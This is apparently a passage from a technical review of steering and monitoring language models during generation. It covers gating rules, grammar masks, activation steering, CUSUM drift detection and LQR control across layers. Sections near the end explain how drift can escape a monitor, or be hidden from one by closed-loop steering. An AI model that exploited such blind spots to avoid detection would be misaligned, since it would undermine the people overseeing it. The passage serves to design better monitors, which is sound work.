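The combination outperformed either model alone in every family. On a task that requires the last letters of several words, the large Gemma model solved 6.7% of the problems, the small one 4.7% and the two together 86%. Some of this gain may come from format. A base model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions can reach an answer but fail to give it in the required form, and a few words from a chat model can fix that. Fei and colleagues also chose thresholds of 40% for Llama-2 and 30% for the others because these gave the best results, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

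In a smaller test, *Nudging* scored about 5 points higher in each family than the better of two dense methods that mix several models' probabilities at every token. As with SIA, this doesn't show that intervening at every token is itself harmful, because the methods also differ in what they do at each token. Mixing can blend a good choice with a bad one, while *Nudging* lets one model choose the whole word.

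An entropy gate with a threshold of 1.0 nats opens wherever the *Nudging* gate for Llama-2 would, because the entropy is at least 1.05 nats when no token has a probability above 40%. It also opens at other tokens. If one token has a probability of 60% and 40 others have 1% each, the entropy is 2.1 nats, so the entropy gate opens but the *Nudging* gate doesn't. Whether it is better to intervene there depends on whether the 40 alternatives matter. Hu and colleagues left *Nudging* out of their comparison because they saw no fair way to match the compute for a chat model with that for a value model.

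### When the rule is a grammar

Sometimes a developer knows exactly which outputs are acceptable, such as when a program accepts replies only in a fixed data format. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid result. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the listed ones. This works with any decoding rule, as long as the developer has access to the model's probabilities (*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, 2023).

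A parser-based mask looks like an ideal sparse controller. The parser checks every token, but the mask changes the model's distribution only where the model might have broken the rules. The KL divergence is the negative log of the permitted tokens' total probability, just as it is the negative log of a single token's probability when that token is forced. If the permitted tokens have 99% of the probability, the divergence is 0.01 nats. No other distribution over the permitted tokens has a smaller divergence at that step.

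A mask can permit a token and then block the model's most likely continuation. Suppose a form accepts only "New Delhi" and "Boston". The model starts its answer with "New" 90% of the time and "Boston" 10% of the time. After "New", it continues with "York" 99% of the time and "Delhi" 1% of the time. The mask permits "New" because it could be the start of "New Delhi", then blocks "York" and forces "Delhi", so the form receives "New Delhi" 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model would answer "New Delhi" only 0.9% of the time, and if the developer discarded the invalid answers, 92% of the remaining ones would be "Boston".

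*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this as a general problem, in which masking guarantees a valid text but changes the relative probabilities of valid texts. Rejection sampling, which throws away invalid texts and tries again, preserves these relative probabilities. However, it has no limit on the number of attempts, and in this example it takes about nine on average.

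If a valid text scores 1 and an invalid one 0, "New" has a value of 0.01 and "Boston" a value of 1. Multiplying each starting probability by its value and rescaling gives exactly the proportions of rejection sampling. The mask depends only on whether a value is zero, so it does nothing at the start, where neither option is invalid, and intervenes one token too late, at "York". Intervening late also increases the total KL divergence, which is 4.1 nats with the mask and 2.2 with the correct proportions.

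One remedy is to go back to an earlier point in the text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats three methods as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they go back after an error. Ordinary masking goes back to just before the invalid token. ASAp, which estimates how likely each continuation is to end in a valid text, returns to the beginning. The paper's own method picks the point at random, favouring recent tokens with high entropy. In the example, it would often return to the choice between "New" and "Boston". Going back further better preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts but requires regenerating more text.

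A forced token can also disrupt what comes after it. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's most likely token at the start of each word, so that it had to use the second most likely. On grade-school maths problems that each normally solved, the Qwen2.5-7B base model got 8% right and the instruction-trained version got 48%. On a programming test, almost no model solved anything, since keywords such as "return" have no synonyms.

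This is much harsher than a grammar, which usually permits most of the words a model prefers. But it shows that a model can't always work around a blocked word, even when another wording would do. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked tokens in the middle of words instead, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 chat model fell to 1%, although it had kept 81% under heavier blocking at the start of words. A gate that replaces tokens should therefore wait for a word boundary, as *Nudging* does by inserting whole words.

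Checking output against a grammar needn't slow generation much. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation. The method computes in advance what each token requires of the parser, so it is worthwhile only for grammars that a developer uses often.

### Gates that read activations

Activation steering needs gates too, because a vector that suppresses toxic language can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. An activation gate can test for the unwanted behaviour itself, whereas entropy measures only the model's uncertainty.

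Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares an activation with a direction that represents a condition, such as a harmful request. If the two are similar enough, CAST applies the full steering vector, and otherwise it does nothing. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes CAST as making one yes-or-no decision for each input, while *GAPS* describes it as making a decision for each token. The difference matters when a harmless prompt leads to a toxic reply, because checking only the prompt gives no reason to steer.

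Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a dial. At each steered layer, a probe reads the current activation a and outputs a number g between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the activation is to come from unwanted text. The method then mixes the original activation with the steered one:

new activation = (1 − g) · a + g · (steered a)

If steering adds a vector of length 4 and the probe outputs 0.1, the activation moves by 0.4. Because the probe's output is almost never exactly zero, DSAS changes activations at nearly every token, though often only slightly. Like a quadratic penalty, DSAS limits the size of the interventions more than their number. The probe needs about two operations per coordinate, which is negligible compared with the rest of a layer's computation.

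Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the probes on unwanted texts and a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. They averaged the activations over each text because nobody had labelled which tokens made a text toxic. During generation, the probe receives one token's activation at a time, which can be quite different from an average. The probes were also trained on unsteered activations but receive steered ones during generation. This can help because if steering at one layer has already removed the signs of toxicity, the probe at the next layer gives a lower reading and steers less.

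*GAPS* extends either method with two further gates that choose coordinates. The first runs once, before generation, and keeps only coordinates that reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. For a useless coordinate, a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one 50% of the time. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps a coordinate only if this share is below about 39% or above 61%.

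At every token, the second gate compares a coordinate's current value with two bell curves, one for unwanted text and one for other text, and opens if the value is more typical of unwanted text. If the coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread, the gate opens when the value is above 1.

*GAPS* tests steering methods under two limits on side effects. Steering must not raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, by more than 5%, or lower the probability the model gives to correct answers on a knowledge test by more than 3%. The table shows each method's best result within these limits. The first two columns give the percentage of toxic continuations. The last two show how often the model still mentioned a concept it should avoid, such as football, as a percentage of the unsteered rate.

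| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept, Gemma-3 4B | Concept, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 65 | 67 |
| CAST with *GAPS* | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49 | 61 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68 | 66 |
| DSAS with *GAPS* | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53 | 59 |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS outperforms CAST, but here neither is clearly better. Choosing coordinates improved the result in all eight comparisons, and most of the improvement came from the gate that runs at every token. With DSAS on Gemma, that gate alone reduced toxicity from 3.52% to 1.26% and perplexity from 15.8 to 15.3. Adding the fixed gate reduced toxicity further, to 0.48%, but raised perplexity to 16.5. That is still within the budget, so the lowest toxicity figure comes partly from accepting more side effects.

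These comparisons don't include a random gate with the same intervention rate, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from good timing and how much from steering less.

The coordinate gates also rely on CAST or DSAS to decide when to act. The gates are set as if unwanted text were as common as wanted text, although most text in normal use is harmless. If a coordinate only just passes the first gate and has equal spread in both kinds of text, its two bell curves overlap so much that its value is classed as unwanted in about 42% of harmless contexts. With thousands of coordinates, some would nearly always qualify for steering. A developer who expects mostly harmless text could reduce this by lowering the assumed share of unwanted text.

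## Detecting drift early enough to correct it

A gate that checks each token separately can miss slight but lasting drift. A reply that is turning hostile may still consist mostly of ordinary words, with harsh ones only somewhat more common than before. To catch this, a monitor has to add up weak evidence over many tokens. Waiting for more tokens makes the alarm more reliable, but the model also generates more drifted text before the correction.

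### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor gives each token a score x. The score follows one distribution, f₀, in normal text and another, f₁, after drift begins. The log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

is positive if the score is more typical of drift and negative if it is more typical of normal text. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of these ratios that can't fall below zero:

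S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + ℓ(x(t)) )

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Without the reset at zero, a long stretch of normal text would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of drift would first have to cancel.

After drift begins, the CUSUM total rises by an average of KL(f₁‖f₀) per token, so the detection delay is roughly h / KL(f₁‖f₀) tokens, where h is the alarm threshold. The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h tokens, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) that, for independent scores, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay at a given false-alarm rate.

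The calculation is simple for scores that follow a bell curve. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises the mean by m. Then

ℓ(x) = m·x − m²/2 and KL(f₁‖f₀) = m²/2

With m = 1, each score x adds x − 0.5 to the total, which is set to 0 whenever it would fall below 0. The scores 0.2, −0.7, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4.

To allow at most one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, a developer can set h to ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The table compares CUSUM with a rule that uses only the latest score and has the same false-alarm rate.

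| Shift in the mean | KL divergence per token | Delay with CUSUM | Delay with the latest score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 nats | 74 tokens | about 1,550 tokens |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 nats | 18 tokens | about 300 tokens |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 nats | 5 tokens | about 23 tokens |

One advantage of the latest-score rule, Xie and colleagues note, is that it has the highest chance of catching a change on the token where it happens, which makes it suitable for abrupt and dramatic failures.

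The threshold of 9.2 is conservative because e^h is only a lower bound on the average time between false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, a standard approximation puts the actual average at about 64,000 tokens. A developer who sets the threshold by simulation could lower it to about 7.4 and reduce the detection delay to about 15 tokens.

CUSUM also has to be set up for a particular size of shift. If a developer sets it up for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is half that, the average increment after drift is zero. The total then reaches the threshold only by chance, after about 108 tokens instead of the 74 needed with the correct setting. With a real shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, it takes more than 1,000. A developer can instead test many possible shifts at once and use whichever fits the recent scores best. When false alarms have to be very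 rare, this works almost as well as setting up CUSUM for the real shift, but the monitor generally has to store past scores instead of a single total.

Whether these delays are acceptable depends on the length of the reply. A delay of 74 tokens leaves time to correct a 500-token reply, but a 60-token reply would end before the drift was detected. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, about one in twenty 500-token replies would get an unnecessary correction.

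### Correlated scores and skipped tokens

Neighbouring tokens in a text tend to have similar scores, so each new score adds less information than an independent one would. CUSUM can allow for this by comparing how likely each score is given the earlier ones, with and without drift. The delay is then h divided by the average evidence per token. If scores follow a bell curve and each has a correlation of ρ with the previous one, that average is

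(m²/2) · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 between scores reduces the evidence to a third, so detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 55 tokens instead of 18. The ordinary CUSUM ignores the correlation but doesn't avoid this delay. Chance runs of high scores last longer when scores are correlated, so it needs a threshold about three times as high to keep false alarms equally rare.

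However, correlation makes a sudden change easier to notice at the start, because a jump stands out among scores that usually change little. In the same example, the first drifted token supplies four times as much evidence as each later one, but gradual drift has no such jump.

A monitor can check fewer tokens and still detect drift almost as well if it chooses well when to check. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a method that lets the running total of scores fall below zero. When it does, the monitor stops checking and raises the total by a fixed amount per step until it is back at zero. The pause is longer when the last scores looked more normal.

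For a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, checking half the samples increased the detection delay only slightly, and checking a quarter added about 6 steps. Choosing half the samples by coin toss did considerably worse, because it halves the average evidence per step and so roughly doubles the delay. Checking fewer samples is most useful when a second model has to calculate the score.

### Reaction times on real text

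*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up. It tested monitors on 2,700 generated texts in which people had marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 contained at least one. The monitors read 33 measurements per token, including the token's probability and signs of contradiction with other text, and were allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens.

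Itkin estimated that the measurements differ by about 3.5 nats per token between faithful and hallucinated text. The CUSUM formula then gives a best possible delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The fastest monitor, a neural network combined with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay for the monitors tested was between 56 and 66 tokens.

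Hallucinated passages lasted only about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes after the passage has ended. A controller could then delete or correct the false statement, but not prevent it. The permitted false-alarm rate was also high for practical use. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a monitor would raise about one false alarm per faithful text.

Using a better score reduced the detection delay more than adding up scores across tokens did. A monitor that judged each token separately took 30.8 tokens to detect a hallucination with a simple linear score and 17.9 with a more flexible one. Adding up the flexible score's evidence across tokens saved another 4.5 tokens. These delays cover only the hallucinations that each monitor caught, so they aren't fully comparable. The per-token monitor with the flexible score caught 40% of hallucinations, and the faster neural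 network may have caught mainly the easy ones.

### Predicting failure from the whole path

Errors in reasoning are harder to label token by token, but final answers are easy to check. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues, 2026) used small models' token probabilities to predict whether their solutions would end in a wrong answer. The predictions were measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed solution gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

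Signals from single tokens were almost useless for detecting drift. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy had an AUC of 0.53, and the change in entropy from token to token had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance. The gap between the two most likely tokens had an AUC of 0.47, as weak as entropy but in the opposite direction.

The same kind of information was much more useful when Trivedi and colleagues summarised it over the whole solution. They took 12 measurements at each token and calculated seven summaries of each, such as the maximum, the spread and the slope. A simple logistic model using these summaries and the length of the text, 85 numbers in total, reached an AUC of 0.86. Failed solutions tended to have a shrinking gap between the top two tokens and more erratic confidence.

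As in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, entropy does contain information about failure, but a monitor has to collect it over many tokens.

The figure of 0.86 was obtained by giving the model the complete solution. A controller has to decide earlier, when the prediction is weaker.

| Small model | Task | AUC after 16 tokens | AUC after 128 tokens | AUC for the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
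| Qwen, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama, 1 billion | GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 1 billion | MATH-500 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | MATH-500 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

On the harder MATH-500 problems, the prediction was still close to guessing after 128 tokens.

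### Early influence and late evidence

As generation proceeds, the evidence of drift improves, but a controller has less opportunity to act on it. Trivedi and colleagues changed one token or eight tokens at various positions and recorded how often the final text came out differently. Changes had less effect the later they were made. The test doesn't measure whether the answer improves, so it shows only how much a controller could affect the text.

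The best time to act also depends on how much harm an unnecessary correction does. In an invented example, 40 of 100 solutions would fail without correction. After 16 tokens, a monitor flags 24 of these and 24 of the 60 good ones. Correcting then rescues 70% of the flagged failures, or about 17. After 128 tokens, the monitor flags 32 failures and 15 good solutions, but correcting rescues only half of the flagged failures, or 16. Acting earlier therefore rescues about one more solution but makes nine more unnecessary corrections.

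If corrections never harm a good solution, acting early is slightly better than waiting. If they ruin one good solution in five, waiting is slightly better, with a net gain of 13 compared with 12 for acting early. When unnecessary corrections do no harm and take little compute, a developer hardly needs a monitor and can correct every solution at the start.

A late alarm is also less of a problem if the controller can start again. Trivedi and colleagues tested two ways of acting after a small Llama model had finished a GSM8K solution. Accuracy reached 59.8% when a stronger model revised the solutions with a high risk of failure, and 87.8% when it solved those problems from scratch. Part of the gap arose because short length limits left some revisions incomplete.

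### Calling a stronger model for help

Trivedi and colleagues then used the prediction to decide when to call a stronger model. As the small model writes, the controller updates its estimate of the risk of failure at each token. When the risk reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the stronger model writes a short passage and the small model continues from there. By default, the controller makes no calls during the first 16 tokens, waits at least 8 tokens after each call and makes at most three calls per solution. The wait after each call, or cooldown, prevents a loop in which the small model's uncertainty just after one call immediately triggers another.

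The comparison was a fixed schedule, in which the stronger model writes one passage at the same position in every solution. The table shows the best setting for each method. Brackets show the average number of tokens the stronger model wrote.

| Task | Small model | Stronger model | Small model alone | Fixed schedule | Risk gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen, 1.5 billion | GPT-4o-mini | 74.5 | 86.5 (104) | 91.8 (141) |
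| GSM8K | Llama, 1 billion | GPT-4o-mini | 47.8 | 75.0 (91) | 88.8 (195) |
| GSM8K | Qwen, 0.5 billion | GPT-4o-mini | 48.0 | 69.5 (118) | 89.5 (224) |
| GSM8K | Qwen, 0.5 billion | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 72.5 (116) | 91.0 (196) |
| GSM8K | Llama, 1 billion | GPT-4o | 45.0 | 68.5 (66) | 86.5 (192) |
| MATH-500 | Llama, 1 billion | GPT-4o-mini | 14.0 | 19.5 (118) | 30.5 (620) |
| MATH-500 | Llama, 1 billion | GPT-4o | 14.0 | 21.5 (115) | 35.0 (562) |
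| MATH-500 | Qwen, 0.5 billion | GPT-4o | 24.5 | 34.5 (129) | 41.5 (536) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen, 0.5 billion | GPT-4o-mini | 24.5 | 37.5 (130) | 32.0 (612) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen, 1.5 billion | GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 46.5 (129) | 42.0 (525) |

The risk gate scored 5.3 to 20 points higher than the fixed schedule on GSM8K, but it also used 1.4 to 2.9 times as much help, measured as text from the stronger model. The advantage is smaller when the amount of help is similar. With a stricter threshold, the larger Qwen model scored 88.0% with 91 tokens of help, compared with 86.5% with 104 tokens on the fixed schedule. The gate was also compared with the estimated score of a fixed schedule using equal help. For this Qwen model, the gate scored higher in 16 of 21 settings, tied in 3 and scored lower in 2. For Llama, it scored higher in 13 of 21.

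Llama's solutions included an average of only 2.3 calls to GPT-4o-mini, but these calls contributed an average of 195 tokens per solution. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, needed 275 tokens per problem when working alone, was slightly faster and got 93.8% right.

The gate also did only one point better than giving the riskiest problems to GPT-4o-mini from the start, which took 185 tokens on average. With a few hundred problems per test, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which problems need help, and little from choosing when to help during a solution.

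On MATH-500, the gate won three of the five pairings and lost two, while using four to five times as much help as the fixed schedule. Since the early prediction was close to guessing, good timing probably explains little of the gains. The quality of the help mattered more. With the same predictor, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o turned a 5.5-point loss into a 7-point gain for the smaller Qwen model.

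A model that is better at solving problems isn't always better at helping another model solve them. GPT-4.1 solved 96.5% of the GSM8K problems by itself, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. But when it helped the larger Qwen model, it brought accuracy to only 79.5%, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's passages were almost three times as long as GPT-4o's, and it spoiled 7% of the solutions, while GPT-4o spoiled 2%.

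Trivedi and colleagues recommend the gate only if the prediction reaches an AUC of at least 0.70 after 128 tokens and the stronger model keeps its passages short. Their own largest gain, 20 points, came with an AUC of 0.69, just short of the first condition. The gate also beat the fixed schedule by 5 to 8.3 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning.

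### Why entropy gates can still work

Entropy-based gates, such as the one in SIA, improve results even if a single token's entropy can't predict failure. They only need to find places where the model could plausibly have written something else.

At the earlier 70/30 split between a sound approach and a flawed one, the entropy is the same whichever approach the model then picks. Entropy therefore can't be used to tell whether the solution will fail, but it does mark a point where a better-informed choice might help.

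A correction may not help even when the risk of failure is high, because the problem may be too hard even with help. Trivedi and colleagues trained their predictor only on whether solutions failed, not on whether calls improved them. The earlier rule for sparse control weighs the gain from intervening against its drawbacks, and neither entropy nor risk measures that gain directly.

A method could combine the two signals, using a path-based monitor to identify which solutions need help and entropy to find the next point where a different token is plausible. Trivedi and colleagues didn't test this combination.

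### Monitors that read activations

Activations can reveal a change before it is obvious in the text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests, as future work, detecting drift in real time by measuring how far a model's activations lie along a direction associated with its usual assistant persona. To set an alarm threshold, a developer would need to know how far this measurement moves during drift compared with its normal variation. If it moved by one standard deviation and the readings were independent, CUSUM would need about 18 tokens to detect the drift.

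A developer might want to watch several directions at once, such as hostility, flattery and dishonesty, but each monitor adds its own false alarms. If ten monitors each produce one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, together they produce about one per 1,000. Raising every threshold by ln 10, or 2.3, brings the combined rate back to one per 10,000, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 5 more tokens.

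In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report results on a related task, predicting whether steering will work. They generated 1.4 million steered replies covering 150 target behaviours, from using emojis to adopting a persona. Another model judged whether each attempt was too weak, successful or so strong that the reply no longer made sense.

To predict the outcome, the method generates the first six tokens with steering and then runs the unsteered model over the same text. A classifier compares the activations from the two runs at several tokens and layers. Its accuracy is measured by F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For steering vectors calculated by subtracting averages, F1 averaged about 0.80 across the three outcomes. For behaviours absent from the training data, it was about 0.72.

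These predictions work after six tokens, whereas Trivedi and colleagues found little predictive signal after 16, but the tasks differ. The steering vector has the same strength throughout a reply, so its effect is already visible in the first activations. In a mathematical solution, the model may not yet have reached the step where it goes wrong. The classifier is therefore useful for rejecting a bad steering strength early, but its scores don't show that it could detect drift that begins halfway through a reply.

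### Drift that the monitor can't measure

No threshold will help if drift doesn't change the distribution of the monitored score. The KL divergence between normal and drifted scores is then zero, and the expected detection delay is no shorter than the expected time to a false alarm.

Control theory has a related concept called detectability. A linear system is detectable if every mode that persists or grows shows up in the measurements. Modes that die out by themselves can go unmeasured because they are harmless in the long run.

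Suppose a monitor measures only how hostile a reply is, and the model makes a false assumption. Because the text stays in the model's context, later steps may keep relying on that assumption. The hostility score would look normal throughout, so the developer would need a second monitor that responds to factual errors.

### When control hides the drift

A controller can also hide drift that would otherwise be easy to measure. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat may keep the room at 20 degrees, so the open window raises the heating bill without changing the thermometer reading.

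The method from Cheng and colleagues, which keeps a toxicity reading below a ceiling, can produce the same effect. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 3, a monitor that reads the activation after the correction gets 3, even if the reading before the correction has risen to 5 and stayed there. The change is visible in the length of the correction, which has risen from 0 to 1 and stayed there.

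Closed-loop steering can greatly delay the detection of drift. Suppose drift would raise a score by one standard deviation, and the controller gradually increases its steering until it cancels 90% of the rise. The steered score then rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, which provides 0.005 nats of evidence per token. CUSUM would take about 1,840 tokens to detect this, compared with 18 without the controller. Steering at a fixed strength doesn't cause this delay if it lowers every score by the same amount, because the difference between the scores before and after drift stays the same.

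If the controller's effect on the score is known, the monitor can subtract it to recover the drift. In a language model this works only approximately, because later layers respond differently to the same vector in different contexts. Reading the activation just before the edit avoids the problem at that token, although earlier edits may still affect the reading through the cache. A separate check on the finished text is also useful, because pushing an activation along the direction a probe measures can lower the probe's reading more than it improves the text.

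Sparse steering leaves more tokens at which the monitor can read the model without a new correction. It also provides a simple way to measure control effort, by how often the gate opens. If a gate normally opens at 5% of tokens and drift raises this to 15%, each token supplies about 0.07 nats of evidence. If the openings are independent, CUSUM could detect the change in about 130 tokens from the log of interventions alone.

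## Choosing where inside the network to act, and how strongly

A gate determines only when to intervene. A controller that edits activations must also determine which layers to edit, in what direction and how strongly. These choices depend on whether the developer wants to minimize the size of the edits, which leads to slight changes in many places, or the number of places edited, which leads to stronger changes in a few.

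### The shortest push across a boundary

Suppose a linear probe w assigns an activation h the score w·h, and a developer wants this score to be at most c. If it already is, the shortest correction is the zero vector. Otherwise, the controller must add a vector δ to h that lowers the score by the excess, w·h − c.

Any such vector has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles makes δ longer without changing the reading, so the shortest δ doesn't have one. This leaves

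δ = −( (w·h − c) / ‖w‖² ) · w if w·h > c, and δ = 0 otherwise

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The correction moves h to the nearest point on the boundary.

In two dimensions, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let c = 10. The activation h = (4, 2) gives a reading of 20, which exceeds c by 10. The shortest correction is −(10/25) · (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The corrected activation is (2.8, 0.4), and its reading is 10.

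This correction changes both coordinates. Lowering only the second coordinate, from 2 to −0.5, also brings the reading to 10, but the push then has length 2.5. If the developer minimised the sum of the absolute changes instead of the length, changing only the second coordinate would be better, with a total of 2.5 compared with 2.8 for changing both. As in the cart example, L2 spreads the change and L1 concentrates it. As the number of coordinates grows, changing only one requires a longer push relative to the shortest one. If 1,000 coordinates had equal weight in the probe, the push would be about 32 times as long.

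Cheng and colleagues apply the shortest correction at every layer. Their probes estimate the probability that a text is toxic, and the developer sets a limit p on that probability, which corresponds to a ceiling of

c = ln( p / (1 − p) )

When a probe gives a text a 90% probability of being toxic, its reading is 2.2. Reducing that probability to 50% requires lowering the reading by 2.2, reducing it to 10% requires 4.4, and reducing it to 1% requires 6.8. A stricter limit makes each correction larger and corrections more frequent.

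The controller leaves harmless text alone because it minimises the length of its push while keeping the toxicity estimate within a limit. Cheng and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, in which the controller minimises the toxicity estimate while keeping the push within a fixed length. The best push then has the maximum length at every layer and every token, however harmless the text, because a lower estimate is always possible. They didn't test this version.

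### A guarantee about the probe

Cheng and colleagues proved that, after each correction, the probe's estimate at that layer is at most p. This holds whatever the earlier layers did, because the controller calculates each correction from the activation that reaches the layer. The proof doesn't limit the toxicity of the text itself, which also depends on how well the probe detects toxicity.

The probes were trained on 30,000 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Their average accuracy across layers was between 86% and 90%. Three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters then continued a set of prompts, and a separate classifier judged the results. The main comparison covered texts that were toxic without steering, 25 for Llama and 37 each for Mistral and Pythia.

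The probe estimates stayed below the limit, as the theorem requires. Stricter limits also reduced the share of texts that the classifier judged toxic, but that share stayed within the limit p only for Mistral. Mistral's probe scores also correlated most strongly with the classifier's scores (0.38, compared with 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia).

Strict limits can damage the text. In the only example that Cheng and colleagues print in full, a limit of 1% made Mistral fill its reply with quotation marks, while Llama and Pythia still wrote ordinary sentences. Checking and correcting every layer increased the time per token by 8% to 17%.

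### Planning across layers

Correcting each layer separately ignores what later layers do to the push. Cheng and colleagues accepted this because a joint solution would require sending gradients back through the network during generation. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, do most of that work in advance. They approximate each layer by a matrix A, which describes how the layer transforms a small deviation from a typical activation:

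deviation after the layer = A · (deviation before the layer) + push

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from 1960, is a standard engineering method for systems of this form. It minimises a penalty on the squared deviations plus a penalty on the squared pushes.

Suppose, for example, that an unwanted reading of 3 enters the first of two layers. The first layer doubles it, and the second leaves it unchanged. The controller can lower the reading after each layer, and it minimises the square of the final reading plus the squares of the two reductions.

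The calculation starts at the end. If the second layer puts out a reading of x, the best push is x/2. This leaves a reading of x/2 and a total penalty of x²/2. The first push, u, then has to minimise

u² + (6 − u)²/2

where 6 is the doubled reading and the second term is the penalty still to come. The best value is 2. The first push therefore lowers the reading from 6 to 4, the second lowers it from 4 to 2, and the total penalty is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

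The controller removes a third of the reading after the first layer and half after the second. It can calculate these fractions, which determine what engineers call the gains, before it processes any text. The size of each push still depends on the actual reading. If the first layer behaves unexpectedly and the reading is 5 instead of 4 when it reaches the second layer, the second push becomes 2.5 instead of 2.

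The example also shows why LQR isn't sparse. With only one push allowed, the best choice is to lower the reading by 3, for a total penalty of 18. Two smaller pushes are again better because the penalty is squared. If each push also added a fixed penalty of between 6 and 18, a single push would be best.

### LQR inside a language model

As the direction v for each layer, Skifstad and colleagues use the usual difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted text, scaled to length 1. The target reading b is proportional to the length of that difference before scaling, so it adjusts to layers with larger activations. The push at each layer is then

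u = (b − v·h) · Kv

where K is the matrix of gains from the backward calculation. Kv is a fixed vector for each layer, so this is ordinary activation steering with a strength that depends on the current reading. Skifstad and colleagues mention the memory needed to store the gains as a drawback, but to steer a single behaviour a developer would need to store only this one vector per layer.

The method steers towards a target instead of enforcing a limit, so it has no dead zone. At every layer and for every generated token, it raises the reading when it is below b and lowers it when it is above.

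The fixed gains work only if the layers transform deviations in much the same way for any text. Skifstad and colleagues compared the matrices for 50 texts at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when two matrices have the same dominant directions. For arbitrary texts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For texts on one topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The approximation is therefore rough in the middle layers, and feedback has to correct some of the error.

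They also derived a bound on how far the activations can stray from the planned path. Each layer adds an error that grows with the square of the current deviation, and later layers may amplify or dampen it. The bound held in ten test runs, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt because they estimated its constants from sampled runs. Like the guarantee for the probes, it applies to activations, not the finished text.

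### Results for concepts and toxicity

In one test, Skifstad and colleagues steered models towards a chosen concept as the models continued the phrase "Once upon a time". They generated 500 continuations for each setting and had another model judge whether the concept appeared. Changing the target reading changed how often the concept appeared, but the relationship varied between concepts, so a developer would have to tune the strength for each one.

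The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts, repeated five times. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations and the perplexity of the text, as measured by a separate model.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, LQR | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.18 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.12 | 9.0 | 22.4 |
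| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.14 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
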